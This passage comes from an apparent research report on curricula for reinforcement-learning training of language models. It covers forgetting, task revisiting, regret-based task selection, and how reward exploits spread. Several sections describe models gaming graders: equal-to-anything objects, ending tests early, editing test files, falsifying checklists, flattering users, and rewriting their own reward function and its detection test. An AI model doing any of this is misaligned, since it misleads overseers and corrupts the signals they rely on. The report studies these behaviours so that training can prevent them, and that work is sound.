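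Repetition can also make a skill fragile without lowering its score. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on correct solutions to math problems. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another trained on 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of new problems. After one pass of unrelated training on everyday instructions, the first copy fell to 86.0% and the second stayed at 94.8%. A third copy trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different solution each time, and it scored 95.0%, so the harm came from repeating the solutions rather than the problems.

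In a reinforcement learning curriculum, the model writes new attempts each time it visits a task, so this approach probably avoids most of this harm. Sheikh's results also support revisiting a small amount of earlier material, since mixing 6.25% of the original solutions into a gentler version of the later training prevented the loss.

### AdaCuRL's growing training set

AdaCuRL adds buckets of harder problems to the training set and keeps the old ones. Its competence score c starts at 0. After each 512 training samples from the newest bucket, the program updates the score:

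new c = c + (r̄ − 0.5) × max(1 − c, γ)

Here r̄ is the average reward on those samples, and γ is 0.5. The last factor shrinks as c rises, which slows progress through the harder buckets, but it can't fall below γ. With K buckets, bucket k joins the training set when c reaches (k − 1)/K, and the program then resets c to exactly that value.

With four buckets, the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose the average reward is always 0.7. The first update raises c to 0.2 and the second to 0.36, so the second bucket joins and c returns to 0.25. The third bucket joins after two more updates, and the fourth joins three updates after that. If the model instead averages only 0.4 on the second bucket at first, c falls from 0.25 to 0.175, which delays the third bucket.

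If the program draws evenly from the merged buckets, old problems make up half of training after the first merge and three-quarters after the third. The bucket labels may be out of date by then. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Like Humans*, found that a model's ranking of problems by difficulty moved further from the original ranking as training went on. Their curriculum re-sorts each new batch before training on it but doesn't return to earlier batches.

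Li and colleagues tested the value of revisiting by training a version of AdaCuRL on the newest bucket alone:

| Model and benchmarks | GRPO | AdaCuRL | AdaCuRL, newest bucket only | AdaCuRL, no drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, visual math | 40.6% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, general visual reasoning | 58.8% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, text math | 28.9% | 32.3% | 31.1% | not reported |

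Without the old buckets, AdaCuRL lost about two-thirds of its advantage over GRPO in visual math, nine-tenths in general visual reasoning and a third in text math. Forgetting may not explain all of this, because dropping the easy buckets also makes the remaining problems harder on average, so more groups may fail completely and give no signal.

Li and colleagues also counted how often the average reward on a problem was lower than on an earlier visit. This happened in 1,048 of 5,528 visits for the 3-billion-parameter model and 790 of 5,854 for a 7-billion-parameter model. They don't report how often it was higher, so some of these declines may be noise.

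The last column of the table shows results without the drift penalty, or KL term. Li and colleagues suggest that without it, revisiting makes the model overfit to simple problems. They offer a similar explanation for a drop to 42.1% in visual math when they used ten buckets instead of four, since more buckets mean more repetition of the easiest problems. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure overfitting directly or test a version with neither the penalty nor revisiting.

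AdaCuRL penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, but skips this penalty for groups that give no signal. After each merge, it replaces the reference copy with the current model. In an environment with a loophole, replacing the reference could backfire, because the penalty would then keep the model close to a copy that already cheats.

### Which tasks to bring back

Li's *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a student project at Stanford, concludes that keeping solved problems in training matters more than the order of difficulty. Li trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown problems with three or four numbers. One curriculum used only three-number problems for the first half of training and all problems after that. Another gave each problem the model had already tried a weight of 0.05 + p(1 − p), where p was the model's recent success rate on that problem.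 A problem the model always solved was therefore a sixth as likely to come up as one it solved half the time.

| Training | All test problems | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.0% | 74.2% | 33.4% |
| Easy problems first, then all | 56.2% | 76.8% | 37.3% |
| Weighted by success rate | 39.3% | 54.9% | 24.8% |

The student blames the weighted curriculum's poor result on forgetting, since the curriculum rarely returned to solved problems. It gave untried problems a weight of 4, far more than any problem the model had tried, but the run allowed only 12,800 draws. If the collection was much larger than that, the model would hardly have seen any problem twice, with or without the weights. Accuracy also fell on the four-number problems, which the model was far from mastering. The study used one run per method and 50 test problems, so a failed training run could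 explain the result as well as forgetting does.

Qin and colleagues provide stronger evidence for revisiting earlier problems. Their method, ReMind, puts a quarter of newly mastered problems in a queue. Every fifth step, problems from the front of the queue replace up to a tenth of the batch. A problem leaves the queue if the model solves it in every attempt; otherwise it goes to the back. Review takes up about 2% of training, but average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 60.3% with GRPO to 64.1% with ReMind. Three more runs of ReMind gave almost the same result.

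The model reached 62.9% accuracy when it reviewed random problems it had seen before, so well over half of the gain came without tracking which skills had slipped. Increasing review to 10% of training didn't help. Accuracy was 62.8%, perhaps because old problems displaced new ones.

In Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, which Tambet Matiisen and colleagues introduced in 2017, a program chooses tasks by *absolute learning progress*, the size of the recent change in the learner's score in either direction. A fall from 90% to 70% gives a task the same priority as a rise from 20% to 40%. Training therefore returns automatically to a task when performance on it drops, as long as the program still samples it often enough to detect the drop.

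Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel developed Prioritized Level Replay for video games with many levels. The method favors levels where the agent's predictions of its reward were furthest off on its last visit, because a large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn there. These measurements go out of date as the agent changes, so the method also gives extra weight to levels the agent hasn't played for a long time.

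### Retention in people

People who score perfectly on a test can still differ in how well they will remember the material. *Learning versus performance* describes a 1929 experiment by Krueger in which people studied a list of words until they could recall all of it. Some stopped there, while others continued until they had studied it twice as many times. The second group remembered more of the words when tested up to 28 days later.

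Ordinary GRPO can't reproduce this benefit, because extra practice on a task the model always solves gives no training signal. ReMind can repair a skill only after the model starts making mistakes again.

Spreading practice over time also helps people remember. In a 2006 review of experiments on verbal recall, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues found that people recalled an average of 47% of the material after spaced study and 37% after studying it all at once.

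ASSISTments, the mathematics program in which many pupils got stuck without mastering a skill, has a retesting system built on this idea, which Xiong (2017) describes in *Theory and Practice*. The system counts a skill as mastered when a pupil answers three problems in a row correctly. It retests the skill after seven days, then after another two weeks, another month and another two months. A pupil who fails a retest can relearn the skill and then takes the test again after the same delay.

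Xiong tested a faster version, with retests after three and four days, in a randomized trial at a New Jersey school. Among the 103 pupils who took both tests, average scores rose from 28.8% to 41.6% with retesting and from 29.4% to 34.3% without it. The retested pupils also had more practice, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. A later study of the same system, *Effectiveness of the Automatic Reassessment and Relearning System* (2021), followed 50 geometry students and found no significant improvement in retention after three or nine weeks.

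The retests showed that pupils who meet the same standard can differ in what they retain. Pupils who needed three or four problems to master a skill passed 82% of their retests, those who needed five to seven passed 70%, and those who needed more than seven passed 62%. A curriculum for a language model could record how many checks the model took to pass each level and first retest the levels that took the most, though the pattern may not hold for language models.

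A model's parameters don't change while it is idle, so the gaps between its retests should be measured in training steps, not days. ReMind stops checking a problem after one successful review, whereas ASSISTments continues through four levels. The model trained with ReMind later failed a 16-attempt check on 11.5% of the problems that had left the queue by step 200, compared with 15.3% of the same problems for the model trained with GRPO. However, returning such problems to the queue didn't raise benchmark accuracy when total review stayed at 2%.

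### What revisiting does to an exploit

Returning to an unchanged task can't expose an exploit that still earns the reward. Whether the return strengthens the exploit depends on the other attempts. If the model cheats successfully in all eight attempts, their advantages are zero and it learns nothing from them. If it cheats successfully in four and tries honestly but fails in the other four, each exploit gets an advantage of +1.00, which reinforces cheating. ReMind would treat these mixed results as a sign of a fading skill and bring the task back until every attempt passed.

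This is an inference from how the algorithms work, because Qin and colleagues didn't study exploits. Wu and Tang's experiment is consistent with it, since their models returned to cheating while the same loophole stayed open. But repetition doesn't always have this effect. Four runs on Wong and colleagues' easy problems stayed honest through about 13 passes over the same tasks.

Experiments have tested more directly what happens when the loophole closes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer, by ending the program before the tests finished, or by adding a file that changes how the tests run. Cheating reached a sustained 25% of attempts after about 164 steps.

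At about step 180, when the cheating rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copy with a grader that rejected all three exploits. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, they brought back the faulty grader, and cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps.

The rapid return doesn't prove that the model had retained the exploit in a hidden form, because at a rate of 3%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one exploit about 22% of the time, so training could reinforce cheating from the first step. But Beigi and colleagues found that the model's ability to explain why the faulty grader would accept a wrong solution stayed about the same. Psychologists have traditionally treated fast relearning as a sign that earlier learning survived, and by that standard the exploit lasted as well as a skill would.

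When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits, cheating shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all cases. A repair can also miss the underlying flaw. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated settings that included pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. When the rules were changed, the models adapted to the new wording but kept the same basic exploit. A good score on a repaired task is therefore reassuring only if the repair works.

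A bad score is also ambiguous, because the model may have forgotten the skill. Testing the original and repaired versions at the same time would help to separate forgetting from cheating. A model might try a replacement exploit in a share e of its attempts on both versions and pass a share p of the rest. If the exploit always works on the original version and always fails on the repaired one, the pass rates are e + (1 − e)p and (1 − e)p respectively, so they differ by e.

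| Model | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, skill intact (e = 0, p = 0.9) | 90% | 90% |
| Honest, skill partly lost (e = 0, p = 0.6) | 60% | 60% |
| Cheats half the time, good honest skill (e = 0.5, p = 0.8) | 90% | 40% |
| Cheats half the time, poor honest skill (e = 0.5, p = 0.2) | 60% | 10% |

This paired test is a proposal based on arithmetic and was not part of these experiments. It would underestimate cheating if the model detected the repair and switched to honest work. It could overestimate cheating if the repair also removed information that honest attempts need, as happened when ImpossibleBench hid its tests. The scores from the original version should stay out of training, because training on them would reinforce the exploit the test is meant to detect.

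If the developer saved the model's first attempts, regrading them with a better grader would show more directly whether the model had the skill at the time. This doesn't work for repairs that change what the model can do, such as locking a file, because the model has to attempt the task again. If the test reveals cheating, the developer still has to choose a remedy, such as retraining on early tasks or restoring a copy of the model from before the exploit spread.

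The automatic selection rules would probably respond to a repair without any special design. As an exploit spreads, the score on the task changes quickly, so absolute learning progress would favor the task just when more training on it reinforces the exploit. Once the exploit works every time, the score levels off and the task loses priority. Closing the loophole would make the score drop, which would raise the task's priority again. Prioritized Level Replay would also favor the repaired task, because the agent would predict a reward it no longer received. Both rules would have to sample the task at least once after the repair to detect the change.

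Retests for exploits may also need a different schedule from retests for forgetting. ASSISTments waits longer between tests after each success, which makes sense if a skill becomes more secure with every test. But an exploit can return as soon as a grader has a flaw again, no matter how many earlier tests the model passed honestly. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a retest 40 steps after the faulty grader came back would have come 18 steps after cheating reached 25%.

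## Choosing tasks on which the shortcut fails

A retest exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the tasks. Premise 5 assumes that a curriculum contains enough such tasks and that their graders are correct. Simulated mazes are good for testing the first assumption because researchers can set exactly how often the shortcut fails.

### The mouse and the cheese

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, a mouse that learns to go to that corner does almost as well as one that learns to look for cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates the maze skillfully, but it goes to the corner instead of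 the cheese.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The system's abilities carry over to new situations, but it uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The agent that kept collecting shields instead of apples had the same problem. By this report's definitions, the unintended goal is a shortcut and not an exploit, because the reward is correct in every maze.

A task is *distinguishing* if a policy can pursue the unintended goal perfectly and still fall short on the intended one. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are not distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. The exceptions are those where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy can earn any reward.

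The *regret* of a policy π on a task θ is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the average return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and about 1 when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. Its regret is also zero when walls block the cheese, because no other policy could do better.

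### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training tasks, but it rarely finds the exact maximum. Suppose it gets within a small tolerance ε of the best average, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing tasks in training and β their share after training, when the system is in use. Let C be a shortfall that the unintended goal can exceed on every distinguishing task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the unintended goal perfectly and satisfies both of these conditions:

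V(π, training) ≥ best V(training) − ε

V(π, use) < best V(use) − βC

Such a policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing task and nothing on the others, so its average training return is at most α below the best.

The alternative is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret on any task is as small as possible. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then, for any mix of tasks in use,

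V(π, use) ≥ best V(use) − ε

This proof relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze. One policy can then act optimally in every maze, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, including those that were rare in training.

For example, suppose that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, every maze is solvable, and reaching the cheese always counts as 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a mouse heading for the corner never crosses the cheese.

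| Mouse | Average training return | Largest regret in any maze | Return when the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Looks for the cheese but fails 2% of the time in every maze | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The corner-seeking mouse has a higher average return than the slightly clumsy mouse with the right goal, but its worst-case regret is far higher.

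The result about average return shows that training can produce the wrong goal, not that it will. Whether it does depends partly on what the learner finds easy to notice. In a second maze game, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so a mouse could learn to go to the dish instead. Even ordinary training was fairly resistant to this wrong goal when the mouse's input marked the dish's position only once, but it was much more likely to produce it when the input marked the position several times.

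### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling, which draws mazes from a fixed mix, with two regret-based task designers, programs that choose which mazes the mouse trains on. One, a version of Prioritized Level Replay, stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains the mouse only on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored mazes, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

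The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each mouse on 256 mazes drawn from a generator of distinguishing ones. With random sampling, the share needed to avoid the wrong goal depended on the game:

| Game | Usual training maze | Unintended goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
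| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | Collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

In the third game, only opening chests earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

The regret-based designers usually needed fewer distinguishing mazes than random sampling did. In the corner game, all of them produced mice with the right goal when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, a share at which random sampling failed. ACCEL did so in all three games even at 0.001%, but only when a separate program calculated the exact best return for each maze. These results are based on average returns, which don't show how many mice learned the wrong goal. A middling average could mean that some mice failed completely or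 that every mouse failed in some mazes. Maps of individual mice in the corner game show failures of the second kind, with some mice missing the cheese in certain blind spots.

Regret-based training took about twice as long per run because the programs had to test mazes before choosing them, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the advantage. In the dish game, when distinguishing mazes were very rare, random sampling with 7.5 times as much training still did worse than most regret-based methods.

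The designers failed when the training mix contained no mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. They had none to select, so the mouse learned the wrong goal. ACCEL overcame this when the researchers let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.

The other failure was in the keys and chests game, when the designer had to estimate the best possible return. For each maze, the designer used the highest return the mouse had obtained there. A mouse rarely does well by chance when there are few chests, so the estimates for distinguishing mazes were too low, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

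Choosing the tasks on which the mouse does worst does not work as well as choosing tasks by regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected for poor performance in the corner game, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the store for most training mixes, and the mice performed poorly even in ordinary mazes.

### Estimating the best possible return

Researchers can calculate regret exactly only in simple settings. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates of it on 2,500 simulated robot navigation tasks. One used the best return so far. The other averaged how far the robot exceeded its own predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. Neither reliably identified tasks that the robot could solve only sometimes. The estimate based on the best return tended to rise with the robot's success rate, so it favored tasks the robot had already mastered.

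The same study supports selecting tasks by regret when the estimate of regret is good. A selector that was given the list of solvable tasks and scored each by the robot's failure rate, 1 − p, matched the best method tested, which selected tasks by learnability. Without that list, the same score did badly because it favored impossible tasks.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from the agent's own predictions during an attempt. If the agent predicts a total return of 0.8 partway through but only 0.2 later, a better policy could presumably have obtained about 0.8 from the earlier point, so the regret is about 0.6. The full method averages many such comparisons.

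In mazes where the agent sometimes had to fetch a key to open a door, Prioritized Level Replay did very poorly with the older estimates and much better with this one. Selecting by learnability also did poorly, contrary to Rutherford and colleagues' result, so the best score seems to depend on the tasks.

The agent's predictions can be too optimistic about unsolvable mazes, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. This brings back part of the original problem, because a mouse that always goes to the corner may never have reached the cheese in the mazes that would correct its goal. Learnability can miss these mazes for the same reason.

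*TRACED* (2025) adds a term to one of the older estimates for the error in predicting what happens next in the environment. It proves that the right weight on this term lowers the upper limit on the estimate's error, though this doesn't guarantee a better estimate for every task.

Even a perfect estimate would not ensure that training reaches minimax regret. Earlier guarantees hold only if the agent and the designer reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that their method reaches a local version of this equilibrium on a fixed, finite set of tasks. In their experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because this gave better results.

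### Regret that training can't reduce

A designer that always picks the task with the highest regret can get stuck on tasks from which the agent can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one, but it can't see which is correct, so guessing gives 0 on average. A policy that happened to choose the correct end in that maze would get 1, so the agent's regret stays at 1 however long it trains. Ordinary mazes in the same collection give at most 0.9, so their regret can't exceed 0.9 even if the agent never solves them, and the designer keeps choosing the T-mazes.

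(Unlike the coin-flip question, a T-maze has regret because the correct end is already fixed and only hidden from the agent.)

In another of their experiments, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. In some tasks it could see which lever was correct. In others it couldn't, and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. Guessing had a regret of about 19.7 when the correct lever was hidden and 2.0 when it was visible. A regret-based designer trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden tasks, and the agent never learned to pull the correct lever when it was visible.

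Beukman and colleagues propose setting aside the highest-regret tasks once training on them has settled, along with any others the agent can't tell apart from them. The designer then picks from the remaining tasks, and the agent's behavior on the ones set aside stays fixed. With this method, the agent solved every visible lever task and still guessed on the hidden ones. The researchers designed these tasks to cause stalling and acknowledge that stalling hasn't been a major problem in many standard benchmarks. One reason they give is that rough estimates of regret partly conceal it, so better estimates could make it more common.

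Coding tasks can hide information in the same way. The tests for the SWE-bench Verified problem required a function name that the problem statement didn't mention. A model that guessed the name would pass, so the task has high regret, but practice at programming won't reveal the name. A regret-based designer could therefore keep choosing this task indefinitely. If the model could read the test file, doing so might be the only dependable way to reduce its regret.

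### When the grader is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing tasks. They note that this may not hold in practice, since designers can misspecify rewards for unusual cases. The assumption matters more for regret-based selection, which searches for unusual cases, than for random sampling.

Suppose a replacement exploit would always earn a reward of 1 from the grader, but the model hasn't found it. The best achievable return is still 1, even on a task that no model could do honestly.

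| Task | Model's honest success rate | Best possible honest success rate | Regret with a correct grader | Regret with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Partly learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly luck | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loophole would lead the designer to choose the impossible task, where cheating is the only way to get any reward, instead of the partly learned task it would choose with a correct grader.

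The guarantee of minimax regret is then a problem for the developer, because it is a guarantee of near-optimal return under whatever reward the grader gives. To get within 0.02 of the best return on the impossible task, the model would have to cheat in at least 98% of its attempts. On tasks it can learn to solve every time, it could get that close by working honestly.

Ordinary training puts less pressure on a model to exploit rare loopholes. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of tasks have a loophole that earns more reward than honest work, a model that never cheats is within 0.01 of the best average return. The model can therefore ignore the loophole with little loss, just as a mouse can ignore cheese in unusual places. Exploits can still spread from very low starting rates, but ordinary training doesn't select tasks for having a loophole.

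A regret estimate based on the best return so far can't detect an exploit before the model has used it. On the impossible task, the best return starts at zero, so the estimated regret is also zero. If one attempt in a group of eight then succeeds by cheating, the best return becomes 1 and the average 0.125, so the estimated regret rises to 0.875. The designer would keep choosing this task until the exploit worked nearly every time, after which the estimated regret would fall to zero and the task would look mastered. ACCEL could worsen the problem by filling its store with variants of the task that have the same loophole.

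This argument follows from the definition of regret, and the maze experiments didn't test it. It doesn't apply to known exploits if the designer calculates regret from audited rewards, because those exploits then earn no reward. The designer would still favor tasks with exploits that the audit misses.

### Regret for language models

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies a rough version of regret to a language model. The system samples several answers to each prompt and scores them with a separate reward model. The estimated regret is the best score minus the worst or the average, depending on the training method. The system then writes new variants of the prompts with high estimated regret and trains the model on these variants.

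In one comparison, the language model Gemma-2-9B had a win rate of 51.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 challenging user requests, after a first round of training. A second round on prompts chosen this way raised it to 60.1%, compared with 57.5% for prompts chosen evenly and 54.8% for prompts whose rewards varied most. The gains were larger with better reward models. But the system treats the reward model as correct, and a win rate doesn't show whether the language model learned shortcuts or exploits. Ye and colleagues warn that inaccurate rewards could reinforce undesirable behavior.

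When rewards are 0 or 1, the gap between a task's best and average scores is 1 minus the pass rate if any attempt passes, and zero if none does. The gap is therefore largest for tasks with a single success, and on hard tasks that success is often an exploit. GRPO also reinforces a lone success most strongly, so selecting tasks by this gap and training on them would both favor the exploit.

A reference solution can improve the regret estimate. If a person's honest solution passes the tests, the best achievable return is 1, and regret is 1 − p for a model that doesn't cheat. This score worked for Rutherford and colleagues' robots when the researchers knew which tasks were solvable. Developers would also have to check that the prompt contains enough information to find a solution, since otherwise the task might have the same problem as the T-maze.

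Even with an exact regret estimate, the selected tasks can be ones the model can't learn from. If a language model relies on a shortcut so heavily that it fails every attempt at a distinguishing task, its regret is 1 but GRPO gives no learning signal. The model would need some attempts that don't use the shortcut, demonstrations, or easier versions of the task.

The supply of tasks is another obstacle. ACCEL could not correct the mouse's goal when it had no mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one and no way to make them. For language models, a generator would have to vary the features that shortcuts depend on, and a grader would have to score the new versions correctly. Renaming the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles meets both requirements, but they already knew which shortcut they were looking for. With regret, the designer doesn't have to know the shortcut in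 advance, as long as the generator can produce tasks on which the shortcut fails.

Developers who know the shortcut can add more tasks that defeat it. In the mazes, it was enough for such tasks to make up 1% to 10% of the total with random sampling, but these figures are a poor guide for language models. The number needed in the dish game changed with a detail as minor as how many times the input marked the dish.

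## Task sequences that teach cheating

If the early graders in a curriculum reward small exploits, the model may carry a habit of cheating into the harder levels. The argument for adaptive curricula depends on the early tasks teaching honest skill. Carson Denison of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues deliberately built a sequence whose early tasks rewarded exploits in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Their experiment is the strongest counterexample to the idea that moving gradually from easy tasks to hard ones keeps a model honest.

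### From flattery to reward tampering

Denison and colleagues began with models trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They arranged five tasks so that each called for more skill and more deception than the one before. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), who reproduced the sequence in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, describe the tasks in detail:

1. **Political sycophancy.** A user describes their views and asks a multiple-choice question. The model earns the reward by agreeing with the user.
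2. **Flattery.** A user who is applying to graduate school asks the model to find and rate some poems. The poems are bad, but the model earns the reward by rating them generously.
3. **Checklist with a warning.** A user asks whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive experiment began. Some of the model's own items are unfinished, and the model earns the reward by recording that all of them are complete. A comment in the file warns that the user will check.
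4. **Second checklist.** The task is the same, but the file presents the checklist differently.
5. **Reward tampering.** A user asks how many training episodes the model has completed. No file contains the answer, but the model can open a mock copy of its own training code. It can rewrite the function that calculates its reward, as well as a test meant to detect the change.

The researchers trained models on the first four tasks and used the fifth only for testing. The models sometimes rewrote the reward function, although no earlier task had involved doing so. This happened in less than 1% of attempts, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026). They call the result striking but treat it as weak evidence of reward hacking in general, because such artificial conditions might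 not arise in ordinary training.

The simplest version of the sequence had an artificial feature that matters for premise 1. A model could earn a high reward only by cheating, so its honest success rate was effectively zero. Denison and colleagues also ran a somewhat more realistic version, in which a model of human preferences helped to set the reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues describe the results of the two versions as very similar.

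Denison and colleagues then retrained a model not to cheat on the early tasks. This reduced tampering on the final task but didn't eliminate it. Harmlessness training didn't eliminate it either.

The retraining is a rare direct test of revisiting repaired tasks (premise 4). Beigi and colleagues corrected the grader on the same kind of problem where their model had cheated, whereas Denison and colleagues measured whether a correction carried over to a task that the retraining hadn't covered, and found that it did only partly. A model that passes a retest on every repaired early task could therefore still cheat on later ones.

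Training with a correct grader may put little pressure on a model to forget what it knows about a flaw. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model still understood the exploits after training with correct rewards, but after training with random rewards, its understanding fell back toward that of an honest model. Random rewards aren't a solution, though, because they can't teach the task.

Rates this low are also hard to check. If a retrained model still tampered in 0.1% of its attempts, a test of 1,024 attempts would show no tampering about 36% of the time. Such a rate could matter if a later task rewarded tampering, since one of Prime Intellect's hidden words spread from a rate almost as low.

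### Where the sequence stalled

McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the sequence with GPT-4o-mini, replacing the political questions with philosophical ones to comply with OpenAI's rules. They used *expert iteration*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts a task many times, a program keeps the attempts that score above a threshold, and the model trains on those. If a task produced fewer than ten successes, they stopped the run.

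They did three runs in which the model got one try per attempt, and three in which it could see a low score, reflect on it and try again, up to five tries in all. Both methods had the same limit on how much text the model could write. Each success in the table is a case of cheating:

| Task | Text limit (tokens) | Successes, single tries (runs 1, 2, 3) | Successes, with reflection (runs 1, 2, 3) |
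|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Flattery | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist with a warning | 1,500,000 | too few, too few, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Second checklist | 100,000 | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

When the model had only a single try, two runs ended after the flattery task because the model rarely or never falsified the checklist. The third run finished the sequence, but the model never tampered with its reward. With reflection, the model tampered with its reward in two of the three runs, though very rarely.

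Flawed early tasks therefore don't always lead to worse cheating later. Training can reinforce only behavior the model produces, and in two of the runs the step from flattery to falsifying a record was too large. Designers usually want small steps between levels so that honest skills carry over, but small steps probably help exploits carry over too.

Once the model got past that step, cheating grew quickly. In the third run with single tries, it falsified the first checklist 19 times within a limit of 1.5 million tokens. After training on those 19 examples, it falsified the second checklist 342 times within a limit of 100,000 tokens, about 270 times as many successes per token allowed. The two checklist tasks are nearly identical, so this mostly shows how quickly a single exploit can become common. Before any training, GPT-4o-mini had falsified neither checklist in 10,240 attempts.

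Models could also discover exploits by reflecting, without any training. On the second checklist, GPT-4o-mini cheated in 2% of sessions when it could reflect and retry. More capable models cheated more often, in up to 97% of sessions, although McKee-Reid and colleagues ran only 32 sessions for each of the two strongest, o1-mini and o1-preview. An honest report always got a low score, so the feedback pushed honest models to keep trying something else. Some successes were not deliberate deception, because the model was trying to finish the outstanding items, although the prompt said it was too late.

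### A few bad examples

Denison and colleagues filled their early tasks with cheating, but much smaller amounts can matter. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues did this for Countdown-Code, their arithmetic game with an editable test. They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution.

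When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on o4-mini's examples before the same reinforcement learning. The results varied widely:

| Model | Cheating without fine-tuning | Cheating after fine-tuning on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | did not learn to cheat | peaked at 80% to 90% |
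| Qwen3-8B | did not learn to cheat | peaked at 80% to 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | did not learn to cheat | below 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | did not learn to cheat | below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | did not learn to cheat | near zero |

The researchers removed the cheating examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again to test whether those examples were responsible. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open. The model also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. This is the clearest evidence that removing cheating examples from an early stage of training can prevent cheating in a later one.

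The proportion of cheating examples mattered as well as their number. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Models generally started cheating sooner when the proportion was higher. Even at 5%, or 100 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80% of its attempts. The same model had cheated in less than 20% of its attempts after training on the larger set, which contained more cheating examples. Honest examples seem to dilute the effect, although the larger set also gave the model more practice at the game.

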